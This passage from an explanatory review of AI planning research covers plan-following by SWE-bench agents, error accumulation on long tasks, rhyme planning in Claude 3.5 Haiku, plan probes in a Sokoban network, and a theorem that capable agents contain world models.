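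Devstral-small went through the standard phases in most runs even without a plan, so its closeness to the standard plan is weak evidence that it was following instructions. When the researchers told it to write the reproducing test after the patch, it still wrote the test first. But the instructions had some influence. When the researchers left only the reproducing test out of the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote such tests less consistently than with no plan, and repaired fewer faults than with the full plan.

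All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan, and the drop was especially large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can guide a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry it out properly. This resembles Agre and Chapman's view that a plan is a resource for deciding what to do. An incomplete plan could be worse than none, but this comparison is hard to interpret for DeepSeek-R1 because the model often produced commands that the program couldn't read when the researchers removed a phase from the plan.

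Some departures from the plan were useful. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy faults and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. In a few cases, a model following the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch, without success, to pass it. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and repaired the fault. It may have found the repair by reasoning or seen the answer in training.

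Other departures seem to happen because the plan loses influence as the record of a run grows. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's success rate. Compliance was also 13% lower, on average, on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder and less likely to have appeared in training.

### Mistakes in carrying out a correct plan

An agent may also fail to follow a plan because it makes mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words it gets each turn serve as the plan, and the list contains all the knowledge it needs.

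Most models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs.

If every step has the same chance p of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible.

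In the experiment, however, accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. Even very large models, which were still almost perfect at that point with a correct record, got worse when it contained errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text's existing pattern, so they are more likely to make mistakes after a record full of them. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

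Reasoning also allowed models to carry out many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up as many as 2,176 words and still be correct at least 80% of the time. The limit was 432 words for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. The task has no equivalent of a closed bridge, so a model can succeed at it without reconsidering.

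### Does adaptability predict success at long tasks?

Agents on real tasks meet obstacles to their plans, so one might expect those that adapt well to do better. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested this idea with short, automatically generated tasks meant to measure abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95, where r = 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lay exactly on a rising straight line.

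The strength of this evidence depends on the number of models, which the abstract doesn't give. Under the usual statistical assumptions, with five models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to above 0.99. With ten, the range would be about 0.80 to 0.99. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. Three other short tests also had correlations above 0.8, and the highest of several correlations is likely to be partly luck.

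Even a reliable correlation would not show that adaptability helps a model repair software. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests may rise together across models. A quick test could therefore predict scores on a slower one well, even if adaptability did nothing to help with repairs. To find out whether it helps, researchers could train one of two otherwise similar models to adapt better and compare their repairs.

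### Planning a rhyme

A model may settle something in advance without writing a plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could write most of a couplet's second line without any aim and then look for a word that rhymes. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it.

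In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers broke down the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to go with particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", though that didn't rhyme. The words leading up to the ending also changed so that the new line made sense.

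In this case, the model had something like a partial plan, with only the ending settled, and a different ending led to different means. But it was planning only one line ahead, so we can't infer much from this example about how models handle tasks that take hours.

### Finding plans in a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. In their version, the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

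The network learned by playing, and its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its moves would do. Its good play could have come from quick rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore decided to call it planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

The researchers began by looking for plans in the network's activity. For each square, they trained a linear probe (a simple formula that classifies patterns of activity) to predict whether the player would step onto the square later, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The probes were too simple to find the route themselves, so the network must have done most of the computation needed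 to find it.

Combining the predictions for all the squares produced a map of connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the map change while the network computed its next move. In one example, the network began with a direct route, detected that it was blocked, and built a longer one. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and worked on several routes at once. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute, which is another sign of planning.

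A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's representations of plans. They could make it form and carry out a plan they had chosen. This is the strongest part of their case because it connects the plans to the network's behavior. However, the network had learned only one game, and other systems may solve problems in other ways.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues found a weaker sign of hidden knowledge in language models. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. The models' internal activity seems to have contained information that their judgments didn't reflect. But the probes had the advantage of training on correct answers, and the comparison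 doesn't show whether the models used the information in their internal activity to make plans.

### Does competence require a model of the world?

To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions would lead to. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that agents who are good enough at a wide range of goals must have information of this kind. The theorem applies when the agent can see the whole situation, the probabilities of each action's results don't change over time, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. If the agent can pursue goals with many steps, and its chance of success is always close to the best possible, someone who sees only its choices can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent gets better.

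To see how the proof works, suppose a van starts on 70% of attempts and an agent will try it 100 times. The agent can aim for either of two goals, "it starts at most r times" or "it starts more than r times", and its first move shows which one it has chosen. The better choice is "more than 69" when r is 69, with a 55% chance of success, and "at most 70" when r is 70, with a 54% chance. An observer who tries every value of r will see the agent switch goals between 69 and 70, and can infer that the van starts about 70% of the time. An agent whose chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible would switch at the same place.

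To choose well for every r, the agent must somehow reflect this probability. By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that agents that are good only at single-step goals don't need an accurate model. For example, an agent that always prefers the more reliable of two vans needs to know only which van is more reliable.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with the information. In the van example, the agent could follow a table with one entry for each r, which requires no prediction. The observer calculates the probability from the whole table, but the agent looks up only one entry at a time. Whoever made the table may have planned, or a long process of trial and error may have produced it.

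It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to today's language-model agents. They often work without seeing the whole situation, and they don't reliably come close to the best possible result on every goal of a given length. Even if an agent met all the theorem's conditions, researchers would have to examine its internals and intervene on them, as they did with the Sokoban player, to find out whether it uses its predictions to choose actions.
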